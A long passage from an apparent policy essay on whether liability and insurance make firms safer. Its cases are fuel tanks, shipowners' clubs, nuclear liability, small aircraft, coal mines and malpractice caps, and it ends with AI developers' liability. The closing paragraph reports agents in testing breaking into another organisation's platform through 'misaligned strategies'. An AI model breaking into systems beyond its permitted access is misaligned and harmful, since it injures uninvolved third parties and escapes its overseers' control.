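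In theory, making sites easier to sell could either reduce or increase pollution. Owners who hope to sell have a reason to keep the land clean, because buyers will pay less for a site they cannot fully use. But owners may also be less careful if they can sell a site after contaminating it. Exempting the buyer does not release the seller, since CERCLA claims can also name previous owners. That protects the public only if the seller still exists and can pay. If the seller was a subsidiary with few assets, and its parent has since dissolved it, the public fund may have to pay for the clean-up.

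## Whether insurers make the insured safer: fuel tanks, ships and nuclear power

A public clean-up fund pays for damage but gives polluters no reason to prevent it. A private insurer loses money on every accident its clients have, so it has a reason to make them careful, or at least to charge the careless ones more. The best evidence that private insurance prevents accidents comes from petrol stations. The evidence from ships and nuclear reactors, where accidents can be far larger, is harder to interpret.

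### What insurers can do and what gets in the way

An insurer can charge a risky client more, make the client pay the first part of any loss, inspect its premises, require particular precautions, or refuse to cover it. Insurers can also reduce risk across a whole industry. American car insurers, for example, fund a research institute that rates how well cars protect people in a crash, and they lobbied the government to make airbags compulsory.

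In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) collects many such successes and failures to work out when insurance reduces harm despite moral hazard. Trout wants to judge whether insurance could make AI developers safer, but the evidence comes from older industries. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.

Competition is one obstacle to insurers making their clients safer. Suppose an insurer spends $50,000 showing a refinery how to prevent fires. The refinery is now less likely to have a fire, so a rival that spent nothing can offer it a cheaper policy. Insurers competing for new clients may also charge too little and ask too few questions. If accidents are rare, insurers have too few claims to learn which clients are dangerous. An insurer that gives safety advice may also be sued if something goes wrong.

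Liability insurers can also cut their costs without preventing harm, by helping clients avoid being held liable. Trout cites research finding that cyber insurers hired lawyers who hid damaging information about their clients' security, and that employers' insurers mostly coached employers on how to avoid lawsuits. Strict liability weakens this incentive, because a client gains little by hiding its carelessness if it must pay whether or not it was careless. Under a negligence rule, an insurer that covers a whole industry may also prefer that nobody invent better precautions. Courts tend to judge a firm's care by what is normal in its industry, so once a better precaution becomes normal, every client without it is exposed to claims.

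### Fuel tanks in Michigan

Steel fuel tanks under petrol stations corrode and leak into groundwater, and a bad leak can cost more to clean up than the station is worth. In 1988, federal rules began to require tank owners to have $1m of cover per leak, from a private insurer or a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds, paid for mainly by a tax on fuel. Owners typically paid such funds about $100 a year per tank, whether the tank was new or rusting.

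By the mid-1990s, claims had bankrupted the funds in Michigan and Illinois. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund open. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 every tank owner there needed private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) used this difference to test whether private insurance reduces leaks. Illinois makes a good comparison because its fund had also failed, so the failure alone can't explain a difference in leaks between the two states.

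Private insurers based premiums closely on risk. One large insurer charged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old, and 10% to 20% more after a leak. Some insurers refused to cover the oldest bare-steel systems. At these prices, a station with three 25-year-old tanks would save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year sooner, more than the roughly $2,700 that Yin and colleagues estimated it would cost to do the work early. An owner covered by a state fund would save nothing on premiums, so it was cheaper to wait.

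The study covers about 236,000 tanks. The rates below include closed sites, so they also reflect leaks that owners prevented by shutting a station.

| State | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | −61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | −46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | −49% |

About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout. Michigan owners cut the number of tanks in use at these stations by 16%, and Illinois owners by 1%. The average number of tanks over 20 years old at these stations stayed the same in Michigan and rose by 31% in Illinois. The other half came from closures. The two states lost almost the same share of their stations, but the ones that closed in Michigan had been leakier. In Texas, too, the small producers that left when bonds became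 compulsory had worse records than those that stayed.

### How many leaks did private insurance prevent?

Yin and colleagues subtract the fall in Illinois (2.42 leaks per 100 sites) from the fall in Michigan (3.95), which leaves 1.53. That is 23% of Michigan's original rate, or about 3,200 fewer leaks over eight years. Cleaning up those leaks would have cost $400m, at an average of $125,000 each.

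This calculation assumes that, without the change, leaks would have fallen by the same number in both states. But Michigan started with more leaks, so it had room for a larger fall. If leaks would instead have fallen by the same percentage, Michigan's rate would have dropped to 3.51 per 100 sites without the change, and private insurance prevented about 2,000 leaks. Using Indiana as the comparison gives about 1,600. Private insurance still appears to have prevented roughly a quarter of the leaks that would otherwise have happened, but the estimated savings fall to between $200m and $250m.

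The timing supports the result. Michigan's leak rate was higher than Illinois's every year until 1995, fell towards it in 1996, and was lower in most years after that. Federal rules required owners to protect or remove their old tanks by the end of 1998. The number of working sites dropped abruptly at that deadline in Illinois and Indiana, but not in Michigan, where owners seem to have acted earlier.

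Privately insured owners may have hidden leaks, because a private insurer raises the premium after a leak and a state fund does not. Yin and colleagues think few did. State inspectors visited 30% to 40% of sites a year in Michigan and Illinois, the penalty for not reporting was $11,000 a day, and buyers usually test a station's soil before the purchase. A more serious problem is that owners may have hurried to find and report old leaks before Michigan's fund closed, which would have raised the count before the closure and lowered it afterwards. The study leaves out 1995, but the legislature voted in 1994 to close the fund, so the rush could have begun before the excluded year.

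The published margins of error are also much too narrow, because they allow only for mistakes in recording leaks. Only one of the three states studied, Michigan, changed its policy, and it had a one in three chance of showing the largest improvement even if insurance made no difference. Yin and colleagues called for replication. Nine more states had closed their funds to new claims by 2007, so the data for a stronger test probably exist.

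The study also compares private insurance with a flat-rate public fund, not with having no insurance. It therefore shows the benefit of pricing by risk, but not whether insured owners were more careful than they would have been without insurance. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can environmental insurance succeed where other strategies fail?*, argue that insurance can work for tanks where other policies do not, because small firms escape fines by going bankrupt and regulators cannot afford to monitor every station. An insurer can assess much of the risk without visiting, because a tank's age and material are good predictors of whether it will leak, whereas no such simple features predict which oil well will blow out.

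### The clubs that insure shipowners

Most tanker owners insure against pollution claims through protection and indemnity clubs, which are mutual insurers, owned by their policyholders. About a dozen clubs, working together as the International Group, cover roughly 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. Their standard cover for oil pollution is $1bn per spill, well above what OPA 90 makes the owner of even a very large double-hull tanker pay.

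A club bases each owner's contribution on the size and type of its ships and its past claims, and can ask every member for more money after a bad year. Members therefore pay for each other's accidents and have a reason to keep bad operators out. Clubs require ships to stay certified by an approved classification society, which checks whether they are sound. Clubs also send surveyors aboard older ships and can refuse to renew an owner's cover.

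A club's incentive to prevent spills is weakest for the largest ones, because it bears only roughly the first $10m of a claim and shares the rest with the other clubs and outside reinsurers. If a club's survey prevents a $500m spill, most of the saving goes to them.

Clubs traditionally repay an owner only after the owner has paid the claim, so a bankrupt owner's victims might get nothing. The certificates under OPA 90 closed this gap by letting claimants claim directly from the guarantor. The clubs refused to back the certificates for this reason, and specialist companies backed them instead.

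It is hard to tell whether vetting by clubs prevents accidents, because nearly all large ships belong to one. Ships outside the main clubs are often old or trading under sanctions, so they would probably have more accidents even if vetting did nothing. A higher accident rate among them might show only that clubs can recognise unsafe ships. A better test would compare accidents among ships just above and just below the age at which a club begins to survey them.

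Without such a test, the argument for the clubs rests mostly on their members having the right incentives. Trout reports that scholars agree mutuals are better at preventing losses than insurers owned by outside investors, and that nearly all the best-known successes involve mutuals. Selection may explain part of the mutuals' better record, since careful firms have more to gain from sharing risks with other careful firms.

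### How nuclear liability works in the United States

When the nuclear industry began, American utilities mostly refused to build reactors because they could not get affordable insurance. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which requires reactor operators to carry insurance and caps their liability. Congress has renewed the act several times. The latest renewal, in March 2024, extended it by 40 years to the end of 2065.

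After a serious accident, the operator is strictly liable, and its cover pays for injuries and damage outside the plant even if a supplier or the reactor's designer was at fault. Victims therefore don't have to work out whom to sue, but the designer and suppliers have much less reason to fear a claim.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | The insurer of the plant where the accident happened | $500m |
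| Second | The owners of all large reactors, in equal shares per reactor | Up to about $158m per reactor |
| Above the cap | Nobody is liable, and Congress decides what to do | No fixed amount |

The first layer was $450m until January 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society, a professional body. The Congressional Research Service (2025) counts 95 reactors in the second layer, which makes that layer worth about $15bn and the two together $15.5bn. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects reactors, gives a total of more than $16bn in *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The difference is probably a 5% surcharge that the act allows on the shared payments.

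Sharing the cost this way greatly weakens the incentive of the operator that causes the accident. Suppose an accident does $10bn of harm. The insurer pays the first $500m, and the companies that own the 95 reactors split the remaining $9.5bn, at $100m per reactor. A company with one reactor therefore pays $100m, or 1% of the harm, in annual instalments, whether the accident is its own fault or another company's.

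The same rule gives owners a reason to watch each other, since any of them could have to pay for another's mistake. But this threat alone seems to have achieved little. Congress added the shared payments in 1975, and Trout points out that the industry created no effective body to police itself until after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, when a reactor core partly melted.

The second layer also depends on every owner being able to pay after an accident, when regulators might have shut other reactors too. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined the insurance rules for plants owned by limited liability companies. Such a company may have trouble finding $158m if its only asset is a reactor that has stopped earning.

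### Did nuclear insurers make reactors safer?

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of ordinary insurers, provides the first layer of insurance for every plant. Its nuclear engineers inspect the plants, and it adds a surcharge to the premiums of those they rate as riskier. Trout cites research finding that these ratings correlate with the NRC's reports and the industry's safety index. ANI can therefore tell safer plants from riskier ones, but the correlation does not show that its surcharges made any plant safer.

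The utilities also own a separate mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which insures only members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO is an industry body that inspects plants, grades them and spreads good practice. It relies mainly on peer pressure, but NEIL also uses INPO's inspections to set premiums. In one case, a utility did not act on INPO's warnings, so INPO shared them with the utility's board and the NRC, and the utility's two top executives lost their jobs. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) draws on this record to present the American nuclear regime as a successful precedent.

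Three Mile Island weakens that argument, because ANI was already insuring the industry when the accident happened. Trout acknowledges this in the 2025 paper and suggests that mutuals like NEIL do better than investor-owned insurers like ANI. That may be right, but one accident is very little evidence. The NRC also tightened its rules at about the same time as the industry set up INPO and NEIL, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate the mutual's effect from the regulator's.

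Shared risk can also give companies a reason to hide problems. After the accident, the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and damaging evidence about both companies began to come out. Other nuclear utilities pressed the two companies to settle, and they did.

Insurers may have judged the risk of a serious nuclear accident better than the government did, at least at first. A 1981 study that Trout cites inferred from premiums that insurers expected one about once every 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). A government-commissioned study from 1975 had estimated one every 20,000 reactor-years. According to Trout, an analysis of actual events in 1992 found the insurers' figure more accurate.

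But American reactors have run for roughly 4,000 reactor-years since 1981 without another core meltdown. At one meltdown per 400 reactor-years, there should have been about ten. Either reactors became much safer or the premiums overstated the risk, as they might if insurers charged extra for uncertainty. If reactors did become safer, the accident record doesn't show whether insurers, INPO or the NRC was responsible.

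### Is the cap a subsidy that weakens care?

Critics call the cap a subsidy because reactor owners do not pay for accident damage above it. Estimates of the subsidy vary widely. Dubin and Rothwell (1990) valued it at about $22m per reactor a year under the 1988 rules. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) reworked that calculation and got about $2.3m. The Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000 in 2008.

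The range is wide because the value depends almost entirely on how often the worst accidents happen, which nobody knows. An accident that did $100bn of harm would exceed the present cap by about $84.5bn. The cap is worth about $845,000 a year to each reactor if such an accident happens once every 100,000 reactor-years, and $8.45m if it happens once every 10,000.

Even a large subsidy might have little effect on care, because operators have other reasons to avoid an accident. Cleaning up the wrecked reactor at Three Mile Island cost about $1bn, while liability claims and legal costs came to only about $71m. Removing the cap would also change little for a company that owns one reactor and little else, because a meltdown would ruin it anyway. Sharing the second layer equally probably weakens incentives more than the cap does, since the sharing applies to any accident above $500m.

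Every commercial reactor in the US has operated under the act, so there are no American plants with unlimited liability to compare them with. Some other countries have unlimited liability, but their reactors, regulators and utilities also differ. Japan had no cap when three reactors melted down at Fukushima in 2011, but the operator could not pay and the government had to rescue it. One accident in one country is weak evidence on whether operators with unlimited liability take more care.

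### Where insurance is most likely to reduce accidents

Trout argues that insurance is most useful against rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders. Customers can punish a company for an unsafe product by buying elsewhere, but the neighbours of a chemical plant can't. Companies also tend to ignore dangers they have never experienced, and a premium makes them pay something for those dangers every year.

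Whether insurers reduce the risk then depends on the market. They put more effort into a few large clients than into thousands of small ones, because inspecting a plant costs about the same whether the policy covers $1m or $500m. People in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100m get far more attention. An insurer with little competition keeps more of the benefit of its safety work, and Trout cites Swiss evidence that building insurers with a monopoly invest more in preventing losses. Insurance is poorly suited to reducing harm that takes decades to appear, as it did with asbestos, because the claims come too late to affect the premium.

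Insurers also have to think of a risk before they can price it. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. After the attacks, O'Hare Airport in Chicago paid more than 275 times as much as before for each dollar of cover. Life insurers, who had long planned for epidemics, came through COVID-19 fairly well, while business interruption insurers lost heavily because they had not expected long lockdowns.

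The evidence that insurers' efforts to make the insured safer work better for catastrophes is thinner than Trout suggests. One study Trout cites found that insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes made firms less careful. Trout counts fuel-tank leaks among the catastrophic risks that insurance reduced, but the average leak in Michigan cost $125,000, far below Trout's own $100m threshold for a catastrophe. Insurers could price those leaks well because they had seen thousands of them.

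## Aircraft, coal mines and hospitals: liability changes with more accidents to count

*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) reports 1,778 small-plane accidents in the United States in 1993. By the formula used earlier for oil spills, one year of data before a new law and one year after would be enough to detect a 10% fall from that level, if nothing else changed. Coal mines and hospitals also have many accidents, and in all three fields the law changed on known dates. But pilots and miners, unlike a hotel owner whose beach is hit by an oil spill, can do a lot to prevent the accidents that hurt them.

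### How a plane's age decides who can sue

Until 1994, people hurt in a small-plane crash could sue the manufacturer no matter how old the plane was. The average plane was over 24 years old, and thousands from the 1930s and 1940s were still flying. Cessna and Beech stopped making small planes because of the lawsuits, and Piper went bankrupt. Congress responded with the General Aviation Revitalization Act (GARA), which ended manufacturers' liability for planes over 18 years old with fewer than 20 seats. In 1997, Cessna's chief lawyer estimated that new lawsuits had fallen by more than half.

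The age limit allows a good comparison between planes of the same model. In 1995, the owner of a plane built in 1975 could no longer sue the manufacturer after a crash, but the owner of one built in 1978 could. The manufacturer had settled the design decades before, so if accidents then fell among the older planes relative to the newer ones, the likely reason is a change in how people flew and maintained the older planes.

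Helland and Tabarrok matched the national aircraft register to accident records for 1982–2003. They estimated each plane's yearly chance of an accident, adjusting for its age, model, year of manufacture and use, and for changes that affected all planes in a given year.

| Comparison | Change in the yearly chance of an accident |
|---|---|
| Planes over 18 after the 1994 act, relative to younger planes | Down 11% |
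| Planes that turned 18 after the act | Down 12% |
| 19-year-old planes relative to 17-year-old planes | Down about 15%, not significant |
| Placebo test with an imaginary law in 1987 | Slight rise, not significant |

The published version, Helland and Tabarrok (2012), puts the main estimate at a fall of 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013). The estimate is less precise than the number of accidents might suggest. In the working paper, the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 1% to a fall of a little over 20%.

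The act also revived the manufacturers, so the younger group soon included more new planes. If owners flew these new planes more, accidents in that group would have risen, making the older planes look safer by comparison. The estimate for planes that turned 18 after the act is less prone to this problem because it uses only models that already had planes approaching that age.

### Did pilots take more care or fly less?

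Helland and Tabarrok conclude that owners and pilots took more care because they now bore more of the cost of a crash. The right to sue had worked like free insurance that covered careful and careless pilots on the same terms.

Some of the fall in accidents came from less flying. The share of planes in active use fell by about 5%, and night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by about two thirds from a low base. The study measures accidents per plane per year, so the rate falls when owners stop using some of their planes, even if flying is no safer. If the planes that owners stopped using had been as accident-prone as the rest, they would account for nearly half of the 11% fall.

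Care is harder to measure, because detailed records exist only for flights that ended in an accident. So Helland and Tabarrok looked at accidents that investigators blamed on weather alone, which should happen to careful and careless pilots about equally. In these accidents, pilots of planes whose manufacturers were no longer liable became more likely to have worn seat belts, filed a flight plan, and had the plane inspected within the past year. Seat belts don't prevent crashes, but pilots who start wearing them may have become more careful in other ways.

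The two versions of the study differ on which accidents fell. The working paper found a fall only in minor accidents, which made up 12% of the total. Nearly all of them would have had to disappear to produce an 11% fall overall, and Helland and Tabarrok called that too large to believe. In the same paper, they estimated that the act saved 58 lives a year, which assumes that fatal crashes fell too. According to Tabarrok's post, the published version found that both minor and major accidents fell when no mechanical failure was involved. Pilots already had strong reasons to avoid fatal crashes, so it would be surprising if the act greatly reduced them.

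Liability can also make flying more dangerous by making new planes more expensive. Nelson and Drews (2008) report in *Strict Product Liability and Safety* that manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and say this cut sales of new planes by 90%. Owners kept flying old planes, and Nelson and Drews estimate that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% in 1981–2000. Liability probably explains only part of the slump in sales, because GAO's *General Aviation* also attributes it to other costs, the economy and changes in lifestyle.

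This evidence doesn't show that manufacturers ignore liability, because GARA's effect on old planes doesn't show whether the fear of lawsuits had made their designs safer in the first place.

### When both sides can prevent the accident

Suppose a crash would do $1m of harm, and a $600 inspection would cut the chance of one by 0.1 percentage points. The inspection prevents $1,000 of expected harm, so an owner who bears the whole loss will pay for it. If the manufacturer must pay half the loss, the inspection saves the owner only $500, so the owner skips it.

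The manufacturer has the same problem with its own precautions. If it pays a share *s* of the harm *h*, cutting the probability of a crash by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × *s* × *h* to the manufacturer and 0.01 × (1 − *s*) × *h* to the owner. No value of *s* makes both of them bear the full harm. A tougher liability rule, which raises *s*, therefore makes the manufacturer more careful and the owner less careful, so the number of accidents can rise or fall.

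A negligence rule avoids this if courts demand the right level of care. The manufacturer then takes that care and owes nothing, so the owner bears the whole loss and has a full incentive to prevent it.

### Coal miners and the roof above them

In the early twentieth century, an injured American worker had to prove that the employer was negligent. The employer could still avoid liability by showing that the worker had accepted the risk, that a fellow worker had caused the accident, or that the injured worker was partly to blame. Surveys from about 1900 found that only about half of the families of workers killed on the job received anything, according to *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*.

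States made employers pay more in two stages. Employers' liability laws limited employers' legal defences, and workers' compensation laws then required payment regardless of fault. Under New Jersey's 1911 law, the family of a worker on average pay could expect payments worth about 2.5 years' income, up from about half a year's income under the old system.

Price Fishback tested how these laws affected deaths in coal mines in a 1987 study. His data, as described in Fishback and Kantor's *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (2000), covered the 23 leading coal states from 1903 to 1930. He controlled for mining regulations, coal prices, strikes, the use of cutting machines and the number of days mines were open. The death rate was 20% higher under employers' liability laws and 28% higher under workers' compensation. A 20% increase meant one more death a year for every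 965 full-time miners.

Fishback and Kantor explain this by how miners worked. Miners were paid by the ton, so they lost income when they stopped to prop up the roof. Under the old rules, a miner hurt in a roof fall would probably get little or nothing, because his employer could blame him for not setting the props. With compensation, he had less to lose if he finished loading the car before setting them. Employers could have stopped this only by hiring many more supervisors to walk between remote parts of the mine, and paying the claims was cheaper.

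A miner who took a shortcut did not know whether it would end in a sprained ankle or in death, so compensation could encourage risks that turned out to be fatal. Fishback and Kantor can't rule out that part of the increase came from better reporting, though deaths are harder to hide than injuries.

The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. Under this explanation, workers' compensation should have led to more risk-taking than the employers' liability laws, because it was the more radical reform. But a similar study by Buffum found that deaths rose less under workers' compensation (19%) than under employers' liability laws (25%). Nearly every state had also adopted workers' compensation by 1921, so the later years of Fishback's data include few states without it for comparison.

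### Factories and modern workplaces

Deaths seem to have fallen where employers could control the danger. Chelius studied deaths from machinery accidents in 26 states between 1900 and 1940 and found that both kinds of law reduced them. Buffum reanalysed the data with more control variables and sometimes found a smaller fall, which could have been due to chance. He also found that a 1906 federal law limiting railway companies' defences reduced railway accidents.

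After the reforms, factory and mine owners both had more reason to prevent accidents, but factory owners had cheaper ways to do it. They could fit guards over blades, and a factory foreman could check on sixty men in about two hours, while visiting sixty men in a mine took most of a day.

*Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation* (Moore and Viscusi, 1989) used American data from 1982 to estimate that deaths at work would be more than 20% higher without workers' compensation. The estimate extrapolates from differences in benefits to a world with no benefits, so the exact figure is uncertain. It makes sense that workers' compensation would reduce deaths, because insurers charge many employers more after accidents, and workers are unlikely to risk death for a larger payout.

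By contrast, Fishback and Kantor report that most modern studies find more non-fatal injuries when benefits rise. Workers may take less care to avoid injuries that heal, but they may also report more of them or invent some. A study of liability could therefore find more accidents overall even though the worst ones had become rarer.

Employers can also avoid the cost without making anyone safer. Makowsky and Bacon (2023) found evidence that firms widely register workers under safer job titles to lower their insurance premiums. A firm whose premium is based on a false job title has little reason to make the real job less dangerous.

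### Caps on malpractice damages

American patients who sue for medical malpractice can claim money for pain and suffering as well as for medical bills and lost earnings. Nearly thirty states had capped pain-and-suffering damages by 2014. If liability makes hospitals safer, preventable harm to patients should increase after a state adopts a cap.

The caps do reduce what victims receive. Avraham (2007), in *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Tort Reforms on Medical Malpractice*, analysed more than 100,000 settlement payments and found that caps cut both their number and average size.

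Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that caps on malpractice damages were associated with more preventable harm in hospitals. Their difference-in-differences analysis covers 31 states from 1999 to 2010, including five that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005. They combined 22 measures of patient safety because each kind of mishap is too rare to study alone. Needleman (2022), in *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses*, reports their estimates as a 16% rise in preventable harm and a 31% fall in malpractice payments per doctor.

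Needleman, who was arguing for reform of California's cap, calls this the best available evidence. The main weakness is that only five states changed their law. Zabinski and Black used statistical methods meant for small numbers of states, but no method can rule out that something else went wrong in those states' hospitals at about the same time.

Frakes and Jena (2014), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, found that caps on damages had almost no effect. They used hospital records from 1979 to 2005, which cover the many caps that states adopted in the 1980s. They also studied about 14 states where courts stopped comparing a doctor's care with that of other doctors nearby and switched to a national standard during that period. In states where care was worse than average, the switch raised the legal standard that doctors had to meet.

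| Outcome | Change after a cap | Largest increase within the 95% interval | Change after a higher standard of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital deaths from selected conditions | +0.8% | +6.6% | −7.6% |
| Avoidable hospital admissions | +0.3% | +4.9% | −47% |
| Injuries to mothers in childbirth | −2.2% | +5.7% | −13% |
| Preventable complications of delivery | −1.2% | +6.9% | −40% |

Frakes and Jena argue that larger damages give doctors little reason to do better because the law mostly requires them only to do what other doctors do. Insurance may also weaken the effect of caps, because doctors are generally fully insured and a cap mostly saves their insurers money.

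Some of the estimated falls after the switch to a national standard look too large. The estimate for avoidable admissions shrinks from 47% to 22% when Frakes and Jena add control variables. Regression to the mean could also explain part of the improvement in states that started with bad results. But those states began to improve only when the law changed. Regression to the mean would also have made states that started with good results get worse by a similar amount, and they did not get that much worse. The new standard probably improved care, though perhaps by less than these figures suggest.

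The findings on damage caps conflict less than they appear to. Frakes and Jena measured death rates, injuries to mothers in childbirth, and the quality of care outside hospitals, while Zabinski and Black measured a wide range of mishaps inside hospitals. Hospitals may also pay more of their own claims than doctors do, which would give them more reason to respond to a cap. A cap removes only part of a doctor's liability. When Frakes and Jena estimated the effect of eliminating all damages, their confidence interval for injuries to mothers included increases of up to 33%.

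A 2020 review of 37 studies by Mello and colleagues found that most showed no significant link between malpractice risk and better care. Needleman objects that many of these studies were too small to detect one, and that nearly all the estimates for legal reforms pointed towards worse care when liability fell. That pattern is less persuasive because Frakes and Jena's estimates, which come from one of the longer records, fall on both sides of zero.

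### Who can prevent the accident and who pays for it

In these studies, accidents tended to fall when the law moved their cost onto whoever could prevent them most cheaply. That was the pilot for an old plane, since the manufacturer could no longer change the design, and the employer for a factory blade. In coal mines, by contrast, the law moved the cost away from the miner, the only person close enough to watch the roof.

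Insurance can remove the financial incentive to prevent accidents. An employer whose premium rises after a death still has a reason to fit machine guards, but a doctor whose premium stays the same after a lawsuit loses mainly time and reputation. If injurers' premiums don't rise after claims, raising damages may do less to prevent accidents than raising the standard of care.

### Why oil spills are different

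Bystanders lose the most when a tanker hits a reef. A fisherman can't inspect the hull or train the crew, so compensating him does not make a spill more likely. The rise in coal-mine deaths and the fall in plane accidents are therefore poor arguments against making oil companies pay for spills.

Bystanders also have no contract with the company that endangers them. A miner can ask for higher wages at a dangerous mine, so the owner bears some of the cost of danger even without a lawsuit. Moore and Viscusi found that when the law makes employers pay compensation, workers bear part of the cost through lower wages. An oil company pays coastal hotels nothing in advance for the risk of a spill, so liability adds an incentive that market prices don't provide.

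Rig crews are an exception, because they can both cause a blowout and die in it. The coal-mine result could apply to them if compensation made them less careful. But a rig is small enough for supervisors to watch the work, so in this respect it is more like a factory than a mine.

The payments in these fields were also much smaller than the cost of a major spill. A coal company could survive a claim worth a few years of a miner's wages, and an insurer usually pays for a surgeon's mistake. These studies can't show how a firm worth $2bn responds to the threat of a $10bn accident, because nobody in them faced a comparable threat.

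The problem of splitting the cost does carry over to oil wells, because several firms may share control of the risk even when the victims could have done nothing to prevent the accident. If a well's operator and its drilling contractor each expect to pay half of the damage from a blowout, each has only half the incentive to prevent it. The firm that makes the safety valve would also have a weaker incentive if it expected to pay only part of the damage.

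## What AI developers can be made to pay today

A future study of AI liability will need to establish what developers owe today, just as studies of OPA 90 had to establish what tanker owners owed before 1990. In the United States, that baseline consists almost entirely of old law. Congress has passed no statute on liability for AI agents, as the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) pointed out in November. Agents are programs that carry out a task by themselves, for example by browsing the web, writing code or logging into other systems. People harmed by them have to sue under the same rules as someone hurt by an ordinary product such as a lawnmower, and those rules differ from state to state.

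### How ordinary tort law could reach a developer

In a negligence claim, the victim must prove that the developer was careless and that this caused the harm. Both are hard to prove for a new technology. Courts have little industry practice to compare the developer's conduct with, and the developer holds most of the evidence, such as test results and staff warnings. If a criminal used the model, the developer will argue that the criminal caused the harm, and the claim may then depend on whether the developer should have foreseen the misuse.

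Product liability requires the maker or seller of a defective product to pay the people it injures, including bystanders. Plaintiffs in AI cases mostly allege a defective design or a missing warning. Lawyers usually call product liability strict, meaning that the plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness. But in many states the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm, which is close to showing that the developer was careless.

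The third possibility is strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Under the American Law Institute's widely used restatement of tort law, the activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would fail the second condition. Testing a model that can break into computers might meet that condition, since few companies do this, but the plaintiff would still have to prove that the risk of physical harm was large enough. No American court appears to have applied the rule to an AI developer.

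Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that state tort law is flexible enough to deal with AI. He still urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

All three kinds of claim usually exclude strangers who lose income without injury or property damage, a gap that OPA 90 closed for oil spills. At the same hearing, Senator Josh Hawley gave the examples of an agent that crashes a hospital emergency room and one that shuts down a bank. Patients hurt by the first could sue, but shops that lost a week's sales because of the second probably could not.

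### What courts have decided about chatbots

The best-known case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the Character.ai chatbots, and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He felt he had fallen in love with one of the chatbots, and the lawsuit alleged that Character Technologies neither alerted his mother nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts (L.A. Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai’s assets* (2026)).

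In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the case. The risk-analysis company Moody's describes three parts of the ruling:

- Garcia could bring a product liability claim, because she complained of design features such as the lack of an age check, and not of the ideas the chatbot expressed.
- The court declined to dismiss the claims on free-speech grounds.
- Google could be liable as the maker of a component, because Garcia alleged that the language model underneath the app was built at Google and made the app defective.

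At this stage a court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether the law would then allow a claim. The court therefore did not find that the chatbot was defective or that it caused the death. According to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, Character.ai and Google agreed in early 2026 to settle several families' lawsuits, so those cases will not produce a verdict.

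In October 2026 Character.ai filed for bankruptcy. Investors had valued it at $1bn in 2023, but in its court papers it estimated its assets and its liabilities at between $50m and $100m each. It hopes to use the bankruptcy to resolve all the claims against it, including those of several states (Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*). Besides facing lawsuits, it was losing $8m to $9m a month, mostly on computing and staff. Anyone with an unsettled claim must now share what is left with the other creditors.

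Character.ai looks like the thinly capitalised drillers in Texas, and its bankruptcy makes the ruling on Google more important. If courts keep treating a model's supplier as a component maker, people harmed by a small AI company may be able to claim from a very rich supplier. *Bestfoods*, by contrast, limited claims against the parent companies of polluting subsidiaries.

Other lawsuits are testing how far liability extends. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine are suing OpenAI over their son's suicide, in one of several cases that California courts are handling together. The insurer Nippon Life wants OpenAI to pay the cost of meritless legal filings that someone prepared with its chatbot (Mondaq). Neither Nippon Life nor the plaintiff in *St. Clair v. X.AI* was the user whose prompts led to the harm. St. Clair alleges that users she does not name had a chatbot alter photographs of her into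 sexual images. She is suing only the chatbot's creator, on claims that include strict product liability and negligence (Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026)).

Developers have mostly not used Section 230, the defence that social media companies rely on. This provision of a 1996 law protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. Moody's thinks it is unlikely to apply when the AI generates most of the content, because the chatbot company helps to create the words at issue.

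### Agents that broke into other organisations

The victims of the 2026 hacking incidents were more like the fishermen in an oil spill, because many had no part in the work that went wrong. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where programmers store and share code (Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). OpenAI, which was testing the agents at the time, blamed "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks" and said that a research model it used only internally was mainly responsible.

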